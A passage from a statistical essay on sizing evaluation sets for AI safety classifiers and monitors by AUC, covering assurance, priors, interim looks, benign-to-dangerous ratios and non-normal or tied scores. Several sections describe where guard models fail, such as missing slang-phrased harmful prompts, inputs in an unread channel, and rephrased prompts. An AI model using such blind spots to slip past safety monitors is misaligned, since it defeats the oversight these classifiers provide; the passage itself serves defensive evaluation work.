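The simplest protection is to plan for a lower AUC than expected. A laboratory that plans for 0.93 needs 357 items per class, but about two thirds of them will have been unnecessary if the classifier is as good as it hoped. Williamson, Tishkovskaya and Wilson (2023), in *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance*, warn that cautious guesses about a different input lead to needlessly large trials. For an AUC, it is also unclear how far to lower the planning value. Planning for 0.92 requires more than twice as many items as planning for 0.93, and planning for 0.91 requires more than most laboratories could obtain.

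A pilot set replaces the guess with a rough estimate. Suppose the laboratory tests its classifier on 50 dangerous and 50 benign items and finds an AUC of 0.95, with a 95% interval from about 0.895 to 0.977. If the true AUC is at the top of that range, about 40 items per class would be enough for the main evaluation, but if it is at the bottom, the classifier misses the target and no evaluation set is large enough. Narrowing the range usefully would take a pilot about as large as the main evaluation.

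Pilot results also tend to overstate a probe's AUC. A laboratory that tries several probes and keeps the one with the highest pilot AUC has selected partly for luck, so it should expect that probe to do somewhat worse on new items.

### Averaging over plausible AUCs

Instead of betting on one value, the planner can calculate the Bayesian assurance, which averages over a prior distribution $\pi(\theta)$ for the AUC:

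$$A(n)=\int P(\hat\theta_L\ge\theta_0\mid\theta,n)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Suppose the laboratory assigns a 25% chance to an AUC of 0.97, 40% to 0.95, 25% to 0.93 and 10% to 0.89. With the originally planned 234 items, the assurance averaged over these values is 66%, not 80%. Raising it to 80% takes 478 items (239 per class), roughly twice as many.

The 10% chance that the true AUC is 0.89 limits the average probability of success to about 90%. A larger set makes success more likely if the true AUC is 0.93 or above, but less likely if it is 0.89, because the interval narrows around a value below the target. A laboratory that wanted 95% would need a better classifier or a lower target.

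There are two ways around the ceiling. Williamson and colleagues describe one, from earlier work by Kunzmann and colleagues, which averages only over the values where the treatment works. In the example, that means dropping the 0.89 and rescaling the weights on the other values, after which 306 items give 80%. That 80% is the laboratory's chance of success if the classifier is good enough. The second way, which Williamson and colleagues use, is to fix the treatment effect at the smallest difference that would matter to patients and put priors only on the other inputs. For a classifier, the equivalent would be to fix the AUC at an agreed value and average over other inputs, such as the spread ratio.

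Their stroke trial shows why the whole prior is worth using even then. The uncertain input was how similar patients at the same hospital are. Two priors with almost identical medians both gave a sample size of 450 when the planners used only the median. Averaging over the full distributions gave 600 for the first prior and 750 for the second, because the second put more weight on high values.

Wilson, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies*, take their prior from the preceding laboratory stage of a test's development. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, start from a meta-analysis. In their case study, they calculate how many patients a study in London would need to validate a model that predicts which hospitalised COVID-19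 patients will deteriorate. The model's developers had measured its c-statistic (another name for the AUC) in eight UK health regions.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues pooled the eight results, but they did not use the confidence interval around the pooled average. That interval describes the average region, while the planner needs a prediction for one new region, which is wider. The prediction centred on 0.761, with 95% of its probability between 0.746 and 0.775. They then drew 10,000 possible truths from the priors, simulated a validation study for each, and looked at the width of the resulting intervals. For a 95% interval no wider than 0.1:

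| Rule | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Conventional formula, one assumed c-statistic | 359 |
| Bayesian, expected width of 0.1 | 351 |
| Bayesian, 90% assurance of a width of at most 0.1 | 399 |

Reaching 90% assurance took only 48 extra patients, but a laboratory sizing an evaluation set for a lower limit shouldn't expect so small an increase. The target here was the width of the confidence interval, which is easier to assure than a lower limit. With enough patients, the assurance can get arbitrarily close to 100%, because the width shrinks to zero whatever the true AUC is. The prior was also unusually tight because it was based on about 70,000 patients.

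Sadatsafavi and colleagues assume that London is exchangeable with the other regions, which in effect treats it as one more draw from the same pool. A laboratory could build a similar prior from its classifier's AUCs on earlier families of attack. But the next family is much less likely to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, because attackers look for prompts that the classifier handles badly. A sensible prior would probably be wider and centred lower than one based on past results alone.

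### Looking at the data early

A laboratory can also check the lower limit partway through data collection and stop if it is already above the target. But checking twice makes it easier to pass. If the laboratory uses an ordinary 95% interval both halfway through and at the end, a classifier whose AUC is exactly 0.90 passes about 4% of the time instead of 2.5%.

Wider intervals at each look correct this. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* (Nowak, Mütze and Konietschke, 2022) shows how to calculate them for the win probability, including on the logit scale. The method divides the permitted 2.5% error across the looks, following either the Pocock or the O'Brien–Fleming schedule. With two equally spaced looks, the Pocock schedule allows about 1.5% at the first and 1.4% at the second, so the interval extends roughly 2.2 standard errors each time instead of 1.96. The two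 figures add up to more than 2.5% because some data sets would pass by chance at both looks. The O'Brien–Fleming schedule allows only 0.15% at the first look, which makes it hard to stop early but leaves nearly all of the 2.5% for the second.

In simulations with a win probability of 0.6 and about 80% power, the logit version needed at most 304 patients with Pocock boundaries and 272 with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. But 47% of the Pocock trials stopped halfway, compared with 13% of the O'Brien–Fleming trials, so the average size was about 232 patients for Pocock and 255 for O'Brien–Fleming.

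An interim look suits a laboratory that hopes for an AUC of 0.95 but worries that it may be 0.93. A single evaluation with 80% assurance at 0.93 needs 714 items. A Pocock plan with one interim look needs at most about 11% more, or some 790 items, but if the AUC is 0.95 it has about a 93% chance of stopping at half that number. Of the four remedies, this looks like the best value if items arrive gradually and cost money to write or label, since stopping early saves little when the items already exist.

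The laboratory has to fix the schedule beforehand and take the items in random order, since a first half full of easy prompts would stop the evaluation too soon. It also can't retrain the classifier after a disappointing first look and carry on, because the second half would then measure a different classifier. Adding pilot items to the final data counts as an early look if the laboratory would have stopped on a good pilot result. Nowak and colleagues checked the error rates only for a true win probability of 0.5, so a laboratory testing against 0.90 should simulate its own plan first.

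### Where a target bound could come from

The 0.90 target used so far is arbitrary. If a classifier is already in use, it is better to run it and the new one on the same items and require the lower confidence limit for the difference between their AUCs to exceed zero. The old classifier's AUC is a natural choice for a fixed target, but it is only an estimate, possibly from an easier evaluation set. If that AUC is 0.93 and the new classifier is expected to reach 0.95, using 0.93 as the fixed target takes 508 items per class.

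Shu and Zou also give a formula for this, which needs the correlation between the two estimated AUCs. Prompts that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for the other, so part of the error cancels. For 80% assurance, the formula requires 207 items per class at a correlation of 0.8, 481 at 0.5 and 940 at zero. The planner therefore still relies on a guess, now about the correlation. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes a framework for detecting risks in AI interactions, plans to show that one model's AUC is no more than a set margin below another's. If both AUCs are near 0.80 and their correlation is 0.80, this takes about 500 interactions per domain, or about 800 if performance is lower than assumed.

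A classifier can beat its predecessor and still not be good enough. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) could provide an absolute target based on what the classifier has to do. Suppose the classifier must catch 90% of dangerous items at a false-positive rate of 1%. If both classes have normally distributed scores with equal spread, this requires an AUC of about 0.995. Under the same assumptions, a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 would catch only half of the dangerous items at that false-positive rate, and one with an AUC of 0.90 would catch 30%. These figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the scores, but they show that 0.90 would be a weak target for many safeguards.

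Regulators sometimes state an AUC, though not for safety classifiers. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for software that moves urgent medical scans up a radiologist's queue refers to "high sensitivity and specificity >95% AUC", but doesn't specify whether the estimate or its lower bound must exceed 0.95. One filing for such a device, reproduced by Innolitics, lists "> 0.95" as the AUC criterion but explicitly applies its sensitivity and specificity criteria to the lower bounds. The device's AUCs for two lung conditions were 0.969 and 0.963, with lower bounds just above 0.95, so it met the AUC criterion under either interpretation.

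RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US rules on radiological devices, lists another triage tool, BriefCase, which was tested on 139 positive and 480 negative X-rays. Its AUC was 0.969, with an interval from 0.954 to 0.985. If 0.969 is the true value and the spreads are equal, the formula gives a repeat of that study only about 61% assurance of a lower limit above 0.95.

No AI laboratory, standards body or regulator appears to have published a required AUC for a safety classifier. The closest rules use other measures. The UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) covers tools that detect terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse. In *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024), the regulator Ofcom had proposed that such tools reach minimum scores in an audit, with performance testing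 as a possible second stage. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom's later advice supported the audits but rejected mandatory independent testing. A planner can't use an audit score in place of an AUC in the formula.

China has numerical pass marks, but they apply to the behaviour of the generating model. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard *Cybersecurity Technology* in 2025. According to a summary on the website Tech Jack Solutions, a service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions and refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it should refuse. A service that refuses 285 of the 300 meets the mark, although the lower confidence limit for its refusal rate is only about 92%.

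There is no rule to follow, and the labels in the medical literature are a poor guide for safety classifiers. Shu and Zou quote a scale on which an AUC of 0.8 to 0.9 is "good" and anything above 0.9 is "excellent", citing studies of breast MRI and of blood tests for SARS. Patients who take those tests already have some reason to be tested, and a doctor weighs the result along with other evidence. A safety classifier may have to screen everything. If 100 prompts in a million are dangerous, a classifier with an AUC of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch about 30 of them, on the same normal model as before, and flag about 10,000 harmless prompts. Users can also rephrase a dangerous prompt until the classifier misses it, a problem these medical tests don't have.

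The AUC also depends on the benign items in the comparison. The same classifier might score 0.99 against cookery questions and 0.90 against questions from security professionals, so rating an AUC by its value alone means little. Any target needs to include the kinds of items it refers to.

A laboratory can use its budget to check which target is realistic, but the budget should not set the target. A laboratory that expects an AUC of 0.95 and can afford 50 items per class has 80% assurance of a lower limit of about 0.86. If its safety case needs a lower limit of 0.90, it should know before it starts that 50 items per class are too few for the same assurance.

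### How many benign items per dangerous one

Dangerous items are often scarcer than benign ones. An expert may have to write each bioweapons prompt, while ordinary benign prompts are easy to obtain. Because the AUC compares one item from each class, its true value doesn't depend on how many of each the set contains, so the laboratory can choose the ratio.

Extra benign items help, but less and less, because they shrink only the benign class's part of the variance. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) cites a rough version of this rule, in which the variance is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the two class sizes. In the main example, with equal spreads, the number of dangerous items needed is

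$$n_D = 58.2\left(1+\frac1r\right).$$

| Benign per dangerous item | Dangerous items | Benign items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 117 |
| 2 | 88 | 175 |
| 4 | 73 | 291 |
| 9 | 65 | 582 |
| 99 | 59 | 5,818 |

Increasing the ratio from one benign item per dangerous item to nine reduces the number of dangerous items needed by 52. Increasing it from nine to 99 reduces that number by another six but requires more than 5,000 additional benign items. The evaluation set needs at least 59 dangerous items however many benign items it has, because adding benign items doesn't remove the uncertainty about the dangerous scores. When the dangerous and benign scores have different spreads, extra benign items can reduce the number of dangerous items needed by more or less than these amounts.

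Some planners go further and consider only the size of the smaller class, $N$. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) takes the standard error of the AUC to be at most about $1/(2\sqrt N)$. The paper uses this limit to screen out tiny data sets, which is reasonable, but the limit assumes the worst case of an AUC near 0.5. For 150 items per class, the limit is 0.041, whereas the binormal formula gives a standard error of about 0.011 at an AUC of 0.95.

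If the two kinds of item have different prices, there is a cheapest ratio. Let a dangerous item cost $c_D$ and a benign one $c_C$. Minimising the total cost for a fixed variance gives, when the spreads are equal,

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{c_D}{c_C}}.$$

The cheapest number of benign items per dangerous one is the square root of the price ratio. If a dangerous item costs $100 and a benign one $4, the price ratio is 25, so the laboratory should use five benign items per dangerous one. It then needs 70 dangerous and 350 benign items, for $8,400, whereas 117 of each would cost $12,168. Using nine benign items per dangerous one is cheapest only when a dangerous item costs 81 times as much. Prices should include labelling, which can make a difficult benign item nearly as expensive as a dangerous one.

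In a random sample, the laboratory doesn't choose the ratio. Shu and Zou note that it follows from the prevalence $p_D$ as $r=(1-p_D)/p_D$. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample containing 59 dangerous prompts would have about 590,000 prompts, all of which need labels. Shu and Zou's simulations used at most two benign items per dangerous one, so a laboratory planning a very unbalanced set should simulate that design before relying on the formula.

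## When the two classes' scores do not fit the assumed shape

The main example assumed that dangerous and benign scores are both normal and have the same spread. The formula still requires normality, but it allows unequal spreads if the planner enters the spread ratio $B$ (benign over dangerous), measured on a scale where both classes are normal.

### What the spread ratio measures

That scale can differ from the one on which the classifier reports its scores. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a paper on a related curve for medical tests, states the binormal model in its usual form, which is that some increasing transformation makes both classes' scores normal. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the planner can calculate it without knowing the transformation. Standard deviations do depend on the scale, so the planner can't simply take $B$ from the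 reported scores.

Suppose a guard model's log-odds that a prompt is unsafe are normally distributed in both classes with a standard deviation of 2, and average −6 for benign prompts and −1.35 for dangerous ones. The AUC is then 0.95 and $B$ is 1. If the guard reports the same scores as probabilities, the AUC is still 0.95, but the standard deviations become about 0.04 for benign prompts and 0.28 for dangerous ones, a ratio of 0.15. A planner with nine benign items per dangerous one who entered 0.15 for $B$ would get a requirement of 158 dangerous items instead of 65.

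In their cardiology example, Shu and Zou take $B$ from raw standard deviations. The standard deviation of the blood flow measurement was 1.02 in patients without the disease and 0.93 in patients with it, so they set $B$ to 1.1. Using raw standard deviations is reasonable for a physical measurement that is already close to normal, but not for a probability bounded by 0 and 1. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, avoid the question by setting both standard deviations to 1, even for tests scored on a rating scale.

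### Estimating B from the ROC curve

The ROC curve also depends only on the order of the scores, and under the binormal model it contains $B$. To extract it, the planner needs the probit of each rate. The probit of a proportion $p$, written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the point on the standard normal distribution with a share $p$ below it: 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −2.33 for 1%. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the equation of the binormal curve, which on probit axes is a straight line:

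$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{catch rate})=a+B\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{false-positive rate}).$$

The slope is $B$, and the intercept $a$ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of the dangerous class's scores. The AUC is $\Phi(a/\sqrt{1+B^2})$.

For example, a classifier might catch 75% of dangerous items at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 88% at 10%. The probits of the catch rates are 0.67 and 1.17, and those of the false-positive rates are −2.33 and −1.28. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.50 divided by 1.04, or 0.48, so the dangerous scores are about twice as spread out as the benign ones. The intercept is 1.79, and the slope and intercept together give an AUC of about 0.95.

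A line always fits two points, so a real estimate should use many thresholds. The points also come from the same items, so an ordinary regression through them is rough. Maximum likelihood is better, and Dorfman and Alf published a version for rating scales in 1969. The planner should also check how a paper defines the ratio, because *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* uses the inverse.

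If the points bend away from a straight line on probit axes, no transformation makes both classes normal, and no single $B$ describes the scores. Suppose a classifier gives 90% of dangerous items higher scores than any benign item, but scores the other 10% just like benign items. Its AUC is 0.95. At false-positive rates of 1%, 10% and 50%, it catches 90.1%, 91% and 95% of dangerous items. The slope is 0.05 between the first two points and 0.24 between the last two, a bend that a planner could not detect from the AUC alone.

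Psychologists use the same plot to study memory and perception. In *The effect of intrinsic image memorability on recollection and familiarity*, volunteers' recognition of images gave straight lines, which supported a model with two normal distributions of unequal spread over one with two separate memory processes. The slope is often below 1 in detection tasks. The median slope was 0.86 in one detection experiment in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a study of visual perception.

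A slope below 1 also seems the better guess for a safety classifier, because the dangerous class usually mixes blatant requests with disguised ones. When the spreads are unequal, the fitted curve must cross the diagonal somewhere, and on one side of the crossing it implies that the classifier does worse than chance. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* explains how to find the crossing. With an AUC of 0.95 and a slope $B$ of 0.5, it occurs at a false-positive rate of 99.99%, which is too high for any practical use.

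### When B matters

For a lower limit of 0.90 with 80% assurance at an AUC of 0.95, the formula gives these numbers of dangerous items:

| Benign per dangerous item | B | Dangerous items, formula | Dangerous items, exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 134 | 156 |
| 1 | 1 | 117 | 121 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 134 | 156 |
| 9 | 2 | 31 | 33 |
| 9 | 1 | 65 | 68 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 118 | 141 |

When the classes are the same size, a wrong guess about $B$ has little effect, and it doesn't matter which class has the wider spread. With nine benign items per dangerous one, it matters a great deal. Adding benign items helps most when the benign scores are more spread out, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the benign class. It barely helps when the dangerous scores are more spread out. At a $B$ of 0.5, for example, the formula gives 134 items of each class, or 118 dangerous and 1,062 benign items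 at the nine-to-one ratio, so more than 900 additional benign items reduce the number of dangerous ones by only 16.

A pilot may not show which case applies. Even if the scores were already on a normal scale, a pilot with 50 dangerous and 50 benign items would estimate $B$ only to within a factor of about 1.3 in either direction. If the estimate were 1, an evaluation with nine benign items per dangerous one could need anywhere from 47 to 87 dangerous items. Estimating $B$ from the ROC curve is even less precise, because it cannot rely on the scores being on a normal scale.

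The last column of the table uses the exact variance of the pair-counting estimate. The formula approximates this with the factor $\pi/3$, which becomes less accurate as the spreads move apart. Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, give the exact expression for scores of any shape. With $n_D$ dangerous and $n_C$ benign items, it is

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{(n_C-1)V_D+(n_D-1)V_C+\theta(1-\theta)-\tau/4}{n_D\,n_C}.$$

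$V_D$ and $V_C$ are the variances, within the dangerous and the benign class, of the shares of won comparisons that the DeLong method uses. The last quantity, $\tau$, is the probability that a random dangerous item ties with a random benign one. In large samples, the variance is close to $V_D/n_D+V_C/n_C$. Putting this into the assurance equation gives a sample size formula without the normal model:

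$$n_D=\left\{\frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta}{\operatorname{logit}(\theta)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta_0)}\right\}^2\frac{V_D+V_C/r}{\theta^2(1-\theta)^2}.$$

In the main example, this is $6{,}231\,(V_D+V_C/r)$.

Shu and Zou's simulations did not include a case with both more benign items than dangerous ones and a wider spread among the dangerous scores, which is the combination a safety laboratory is most likely to have.

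### Saturated probabilities

Guard models usually produce a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and evaluators turn the probability of that word into a score. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a study of guard models for Taiwanese users, describes how this is done for Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models. The score is the probability of the first word if that word is "unsafe", and one minus that probability if it is "safe".

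Many of these scores lie very close to 0 or 1. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, revealed prompts to guard models a tenth at a time. Existing guards often jumped from a low score to near-certainty as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that many guards classified a single space as safe with high confidence, and that the word "unsafe" on its own could make many of them classify the input as unsafe with high confidence.

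*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives counts of probabilities near 0 or 1, although for language models that judge mathematical reasoning. When Gemma 3 judged answers to one set of problems, 1,270 of its 1,319 probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, and there were only 144 distinct values overall. Llama 3.1 was less extreme on the same problems, with 977 of 1,307 probabilities near 0 or 1 and 688 distinct values.

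The binormal model can still hold when a histogram of the scores has two tall spikes, because a transformation that preserves the order of the scores may make both classes normal. For example, probabilities of 0.9990 and 0.9999 are hard to tell apart on a histogram, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 9.2. The probit plot, unlike the histogram, can show whether such a transformation exists.

Rounding may erase the order of the scores. If the software stores 0.9999 and 0.99999 to three decimals, both become 1.000 and the items tie. Storing log-probabilities instead of rounded probabilities avoids this and takes no extra effort. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies moral values in text, creates ties in another way. It uses only the language model's 20 most likely words and gives the chosen label a probability of exactly 1 if the opposite label isn't among them. Such a cutoff may have little effect in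 practice. *Auditing the Judge* compared full probabilities with a top-20 version, using 0.5 when neither verdict appeared, and the AUC never changed by more than 0.0001.

Lek and colleagues' own guard has a less saturated score. It estimates the probability of the text if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then takes the difference of the two logarithms. The guard made fewer errors at above 90% confidence than the other leading guards. Its score varies more gradually, which helps with planning, but each class's scores may still not be normally distributed.

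Linear probe scores may fit the assumed shape better because they are weighted sums of many activations. Shire and Kim (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They kept a probe and its threshold fixed while the underlying language model was updated, then tried to explain the new false-positive rate using only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. Their estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90.5% of 63 cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved. The mean and standard deviation therefore describe benign probe scores fairly well. The test did not cover the shape of the dangerous scores, which are more likely to be the problem.

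### Ratings with many ties

Prompted monitors often return a rating with only a few possible values. Even a scale from 0 to 1 can be coarser than it looks. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), the judge's instructions described four bands of suspicion, from 0.0–0.1 up to 0.8–1.0, with gaps between them.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows how common ties can be. Language models rated both responses in each pair from 1 to 5. Llama 70B gave the preferred response a higher rating in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same rating in 42.5%. For InternLM2.5 20B, 69% of pairs were ties. Dangerous and benign prompts should usually be easier to separate than two answers to one question, so a safety monitor would probably produce fewer ties.

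Coarse ratings affect the required sample size mainly by lowering the AUC. In *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013) simulated scores from continuous distributions, grouped them into seven categories and found that the estimated AUC was always too low on average. The loss can be serious when the AUC is close to the target. In the following table, the underlying scores are normal with equal spreads and have an AUC of 0.95. The five-level scale has cuts one standard deviation apart, the three-level scale has cuts 0.6 standard deviations on either side of the midpoint between the classes, and the verdict has a single cut at that midpoint.

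| What the monitor reports | AUC of the reported score | Items per class for a lower limit of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous score | 0.950 | 121 |
| Five levels | 0.936 | 227 |
| Three levels | 0.921 | 757 |
| Verdict only | 0.878 | no number is enough |

A laboratory that measured an AUC of 0.95 using log-probabilities can't use that value to plan an evaluation of the same monitor's verdicts. It needs the expected AUC of the score it will report. It can also try to recover a finer score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares a judge's most likely rating with the probability-weighted average of all possible ratings. The average can take many more values and so produces fewer ties.

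Once the AUC of the coarse score is known, ties have a smaller effect. A monitor that returns only verdicts and classifies 95% of each class correctly has an AUC of 0.95, and it needs 148 items per class instead of 121. Near an AUC of 0.5, ties can reduce the sample size needed. *Optimal sample size planning for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney test* (Happ, Bathke and Brunner, 2018) describes a trial with three levels of albumin in the urine, where 85% of one group and 90% of the other were expected to be normal. Most pairs of patients would tie and contribute exactly one half, so the estimate would vary little. The trial needed 1,754 patients, while a formula for continuous data gave 5,334.

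The DeLong variance remains valid with ties, but some older estimators do not. Brunner and Konietschke show that one of these older estimators returns a negative variance for two groups of five scores, with ratings of 1 to 3 in one group and 3 to 5 in the other.

### Missed families and the largest possible variance

The departure is more serious when the classifier recognises most unsafe items but misses one kind completely. Chu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 665 Taiwanese prompts, and it missed 58 of the 133 unsafe ones. About 69% of those misses had the same form, a mock-gossip question common in Taiwanese internet slang. These prompts looked like idle questions but contained insults or sexual content.

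A guard can also miss every harmful input sent through a particular channel. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only guards blocked none of the 100 harmful and 200 benign inputs sent through a channel they could not read. Both guards separated harmful from benign inputs sent as text. An evaluation set that mixed the two channels would contain one group of harmful inputs that the guards mostly caught and another that they always missed.

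*The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory* describes a mixture account of this situation, in which people attend fully to some items during study and only partly, or not at all, to others. The studied items then form two normal distributions instead of one, and the distribution for unattended items can be identical to that for items the person has never seen.

How much a missed family adds to the sample size depends on where its scores lie. The worst case has a simple limit, which Brunner and Konietschke trace to work by Birnbaum and Klose in the 1950s. For scores of any shape,

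$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\theta)\le\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{\min(n_D,\,n_C)}.$$

A classifier would reach this limit if, for example, 95% of dangerous items scored above every benign item and the other 5%, all from one family, scored below every benign item. The estimated AUC would then be the proportion of dangerous items in the evaluation set that score above the benign items. Its variance would be that of any proportion, $\theta(1-\theta)/n_D$, with no contribution from the benign items.

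At an AUC of 0.95, this variance is $0.0475/n_D$, and the laboratory needs 296 dangerous items instead of 117. Extra benign items do not help, because one benign item gives the same comparison results as a thousand. The laboratory still needs at least 296 benign items for the limit to hold whatever the scores look like, since the benign class could be the one with the wide spread.

Scores below every benign item may seem an extreme assumption, but the benign class can make it realistic. Evaluators often include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", an example Lek and colleagues quote. A guard that reacts to surface cues could score these above a hateful question written as casual slang. Against ordinary benign prompts, the missed family would more likely score somewhere among them or tie with them. All the cases below have an AUC of 0.95:

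| Dangerous items | Needed with equal classes | Needed with nine benign per dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, equal spreads | 121 | 68 |
| 10% missed, tied with every benign item | 141 | 141 |
| 10% missed, scattered among the benign items | 198 | 193 |
| 5% missed, below every benign item | 296 | 296 |

A laboratory that collected the planned 117 items per class would have about 58% assurance in the third case and 42% in the fourth. It could not have discovered this by entering a different $B$, because with equal classes the formula never gives more than 164 dangerous items, however extreme the ratio.

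### Planning without the normal model

The safest remedy is to plan for the largest possible variance. The planner then needs no spread ratio, pilot or transformation, but the sample size is about two and a half times the original. If the scores are in fact normal with equal spreads, 296 items per class give about 99% assurance instead of 80%. The planner still has to guess the AUC correctly, because this remedy removes only the assumption about shape.

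Hanley and McNeil's variance formula, which several calculators use, does not guarantee a large enough sample when the scores do not fit the assumed shape. Hanley and McNeil based it on exponential scores because these seemed to give a larger variance than other distributions, but Brunner and Konietschke point out that they do not give the largest variance possible. In the main example, the formula leads to 159 items per class on the logit scale.

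A laboratory with a pilot set can use it to estimate $V_D$ and $V_C$ for the distribution-free formula. Shu and Zou suggest replacing $f(\theta)$ with another variance function when the binormal model is unsuitable. But a small pilot contains few ranking errors, so the estimates can be far off. Suppose that the classifier misses 5% of dangerous items, placing them below every benign item, and the pilot has 50 dangerous items. More than a quarter of such pilots would contain at most one missed item. With one missed item, the estimated $V_D$ is 0.0196 and the formula gives a sample size of 123 dangerous items. With five, it gives 561, while the correct number is 296.

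It is better to express the pilot's variance as a fraction of the largest variance possible at the pilot's AUC, then multiply that fraction by the largest variance possible at the AUC assumed in the plan. In the example, the fraction is 100% whether the pilot has one missed item or five, so either pilot leads to the correct 296. Normally distributed scores with equal spreads give a fraction of about 41%. The method fails if the pilot has no ranking errors, because the fraction is then zero divided by zero.

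The same check works on published results. For Alfano and colleagues' cyber-misuse probe, with an AUC of 0.962 and 750 benign requests, the largest possible standard error is 0.007. The reported standard error was 0.004, so the variance was roughly a third of the maximum. Normal scores with equal spreads would give almost the same standard error as the reported one. Although the reported figure is rounded to one significant digit, it is small enough that the set is unlikely to contain a large family of bottom-ranked requests.

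Happ and colleagues use pilot scores more fully by treating them as if they were the true distribution. They calculate the equivalents of $V_D$ and $V_C$ from it and obtain a sample size, then draw 10,000 data sets of that size from the same distribution to check the power. In one example, they took seizure counts from 28 epilepsy patients on a placebo and halved each count to represent an effective drug. The calculation gave 24 patients per group for 80% power, and the simulated power was 80.2%. Because the simulation drew from the distribution used in the plan, this agreement confirms the arithmetic but does not test how well the 28 patients represent those in the next trial.

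Their test compares the win probability between two groups against one half, so a laboratory with a target of 0.90 has to simulate its own analysis. It can draw dangerous and benign scores from the pilot with replacement, calculate the AUC and the logit interval with the DeLong variance, and repeat this several thousand times. It then increases the number of items until 80% of the lower limits reach 0.90. This method accounts for ties, saturation and unequal spreads without modeling them separately.

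The pilot AUC will rarely equal the AUC in the plan, so the laboratory also has to decide how to adjust the pilot scores to match. Happ and colleagues halved the seizure counts instead of subtracting a fixed number, because two fewer seizures mean much more to a patient who has three than to one who has twenty. For a classifier, the laboratory could reach the same AUC either by lowering every dangerous item's score slightly or by moving a few dangerous items to the bottom of the ranking, but the second change can require an evaluation set more than twice as large.

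Resampling cannot produce a family of attacks that the pilot did not contain, such as slang questions. The laboratory can add such a family by hand, for example by giving 5% of the simulated dangerous items scores below every benign one while keeping the overall AUC at the planned value. If the assurance then falls too far, the laboratory should budget for 296 dangerous items. That is a sensible starting figure, even before the pilot, for a classifier that has to cover several unrelated kinds of harm.

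## When the classifier makes almost no ranking errors

An evaluation set of the planned size gives the planned assurance only if the confidence interval behaves as assumed, and it may not when the AUC is near 1. The AUC estimate and its standard error then depend on a few misranked items. If the set happens to contain none of them, the estimate will be too high and its standard error too small.

### How often the intervals contain the true AUC

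Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, simulated studies with normal scores and counted how often different 95% intervals contained the true AUC. With 40 participants in two equal classes and an AUC of 0.90, coverage was 88% for an interval using Bamber's variance, 89% for the untransformed Mann–Whitney interval, and 90% for the binormal interval, even though the scores met its normality assumption. The logit interval did much better, with slightly high coverage (up to 96%) for 40 participants and about 95% for 100 or 200.

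These results are compatible with the near-nominal coverage that Shu and Zou found, because Shu and Zou tested only the logit interval. *ssROC* (2023), a study of algorithms that identify patients' conditions from medical records, reports coverage for both intervals on the same simulated data. With 75 labelled patients, coverage was 89.8% for the untransformed interval and 94.9% for the logit interval. With 500 patients, the figures were 94.5% and 95.2%.

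The untransformed interval tends to put the lower limit too high. For a pancreatic cancer marker with an estimated AUC of 0.86, Kottas and colleagues calculated a lower limit of 0.802 without the transformation and 0.790 with it, so only the untransformed limit would meet a target of 0.80.

The two simulation studies give different results for unequal spreads. Kottas and colleagues report that the logit interval's median coverage fell to 89% when the diseased group had the narrower spread, and that it also fell when that group had the wider one. Shu and Zou found coverage of 94.5% to 95.5% with a spread ratio of 2. Shu and Zou's result looks more reliable. When the two groups are the same size, swapping their names turns a ratio of one half into a ratio of 2, so the intervals should have the same average width in both cases. In Kottas and colleagues' simulation, the intervals widened in one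 case and narrowed in the other, which suggests that the true AUC in those runs was not the intended one.

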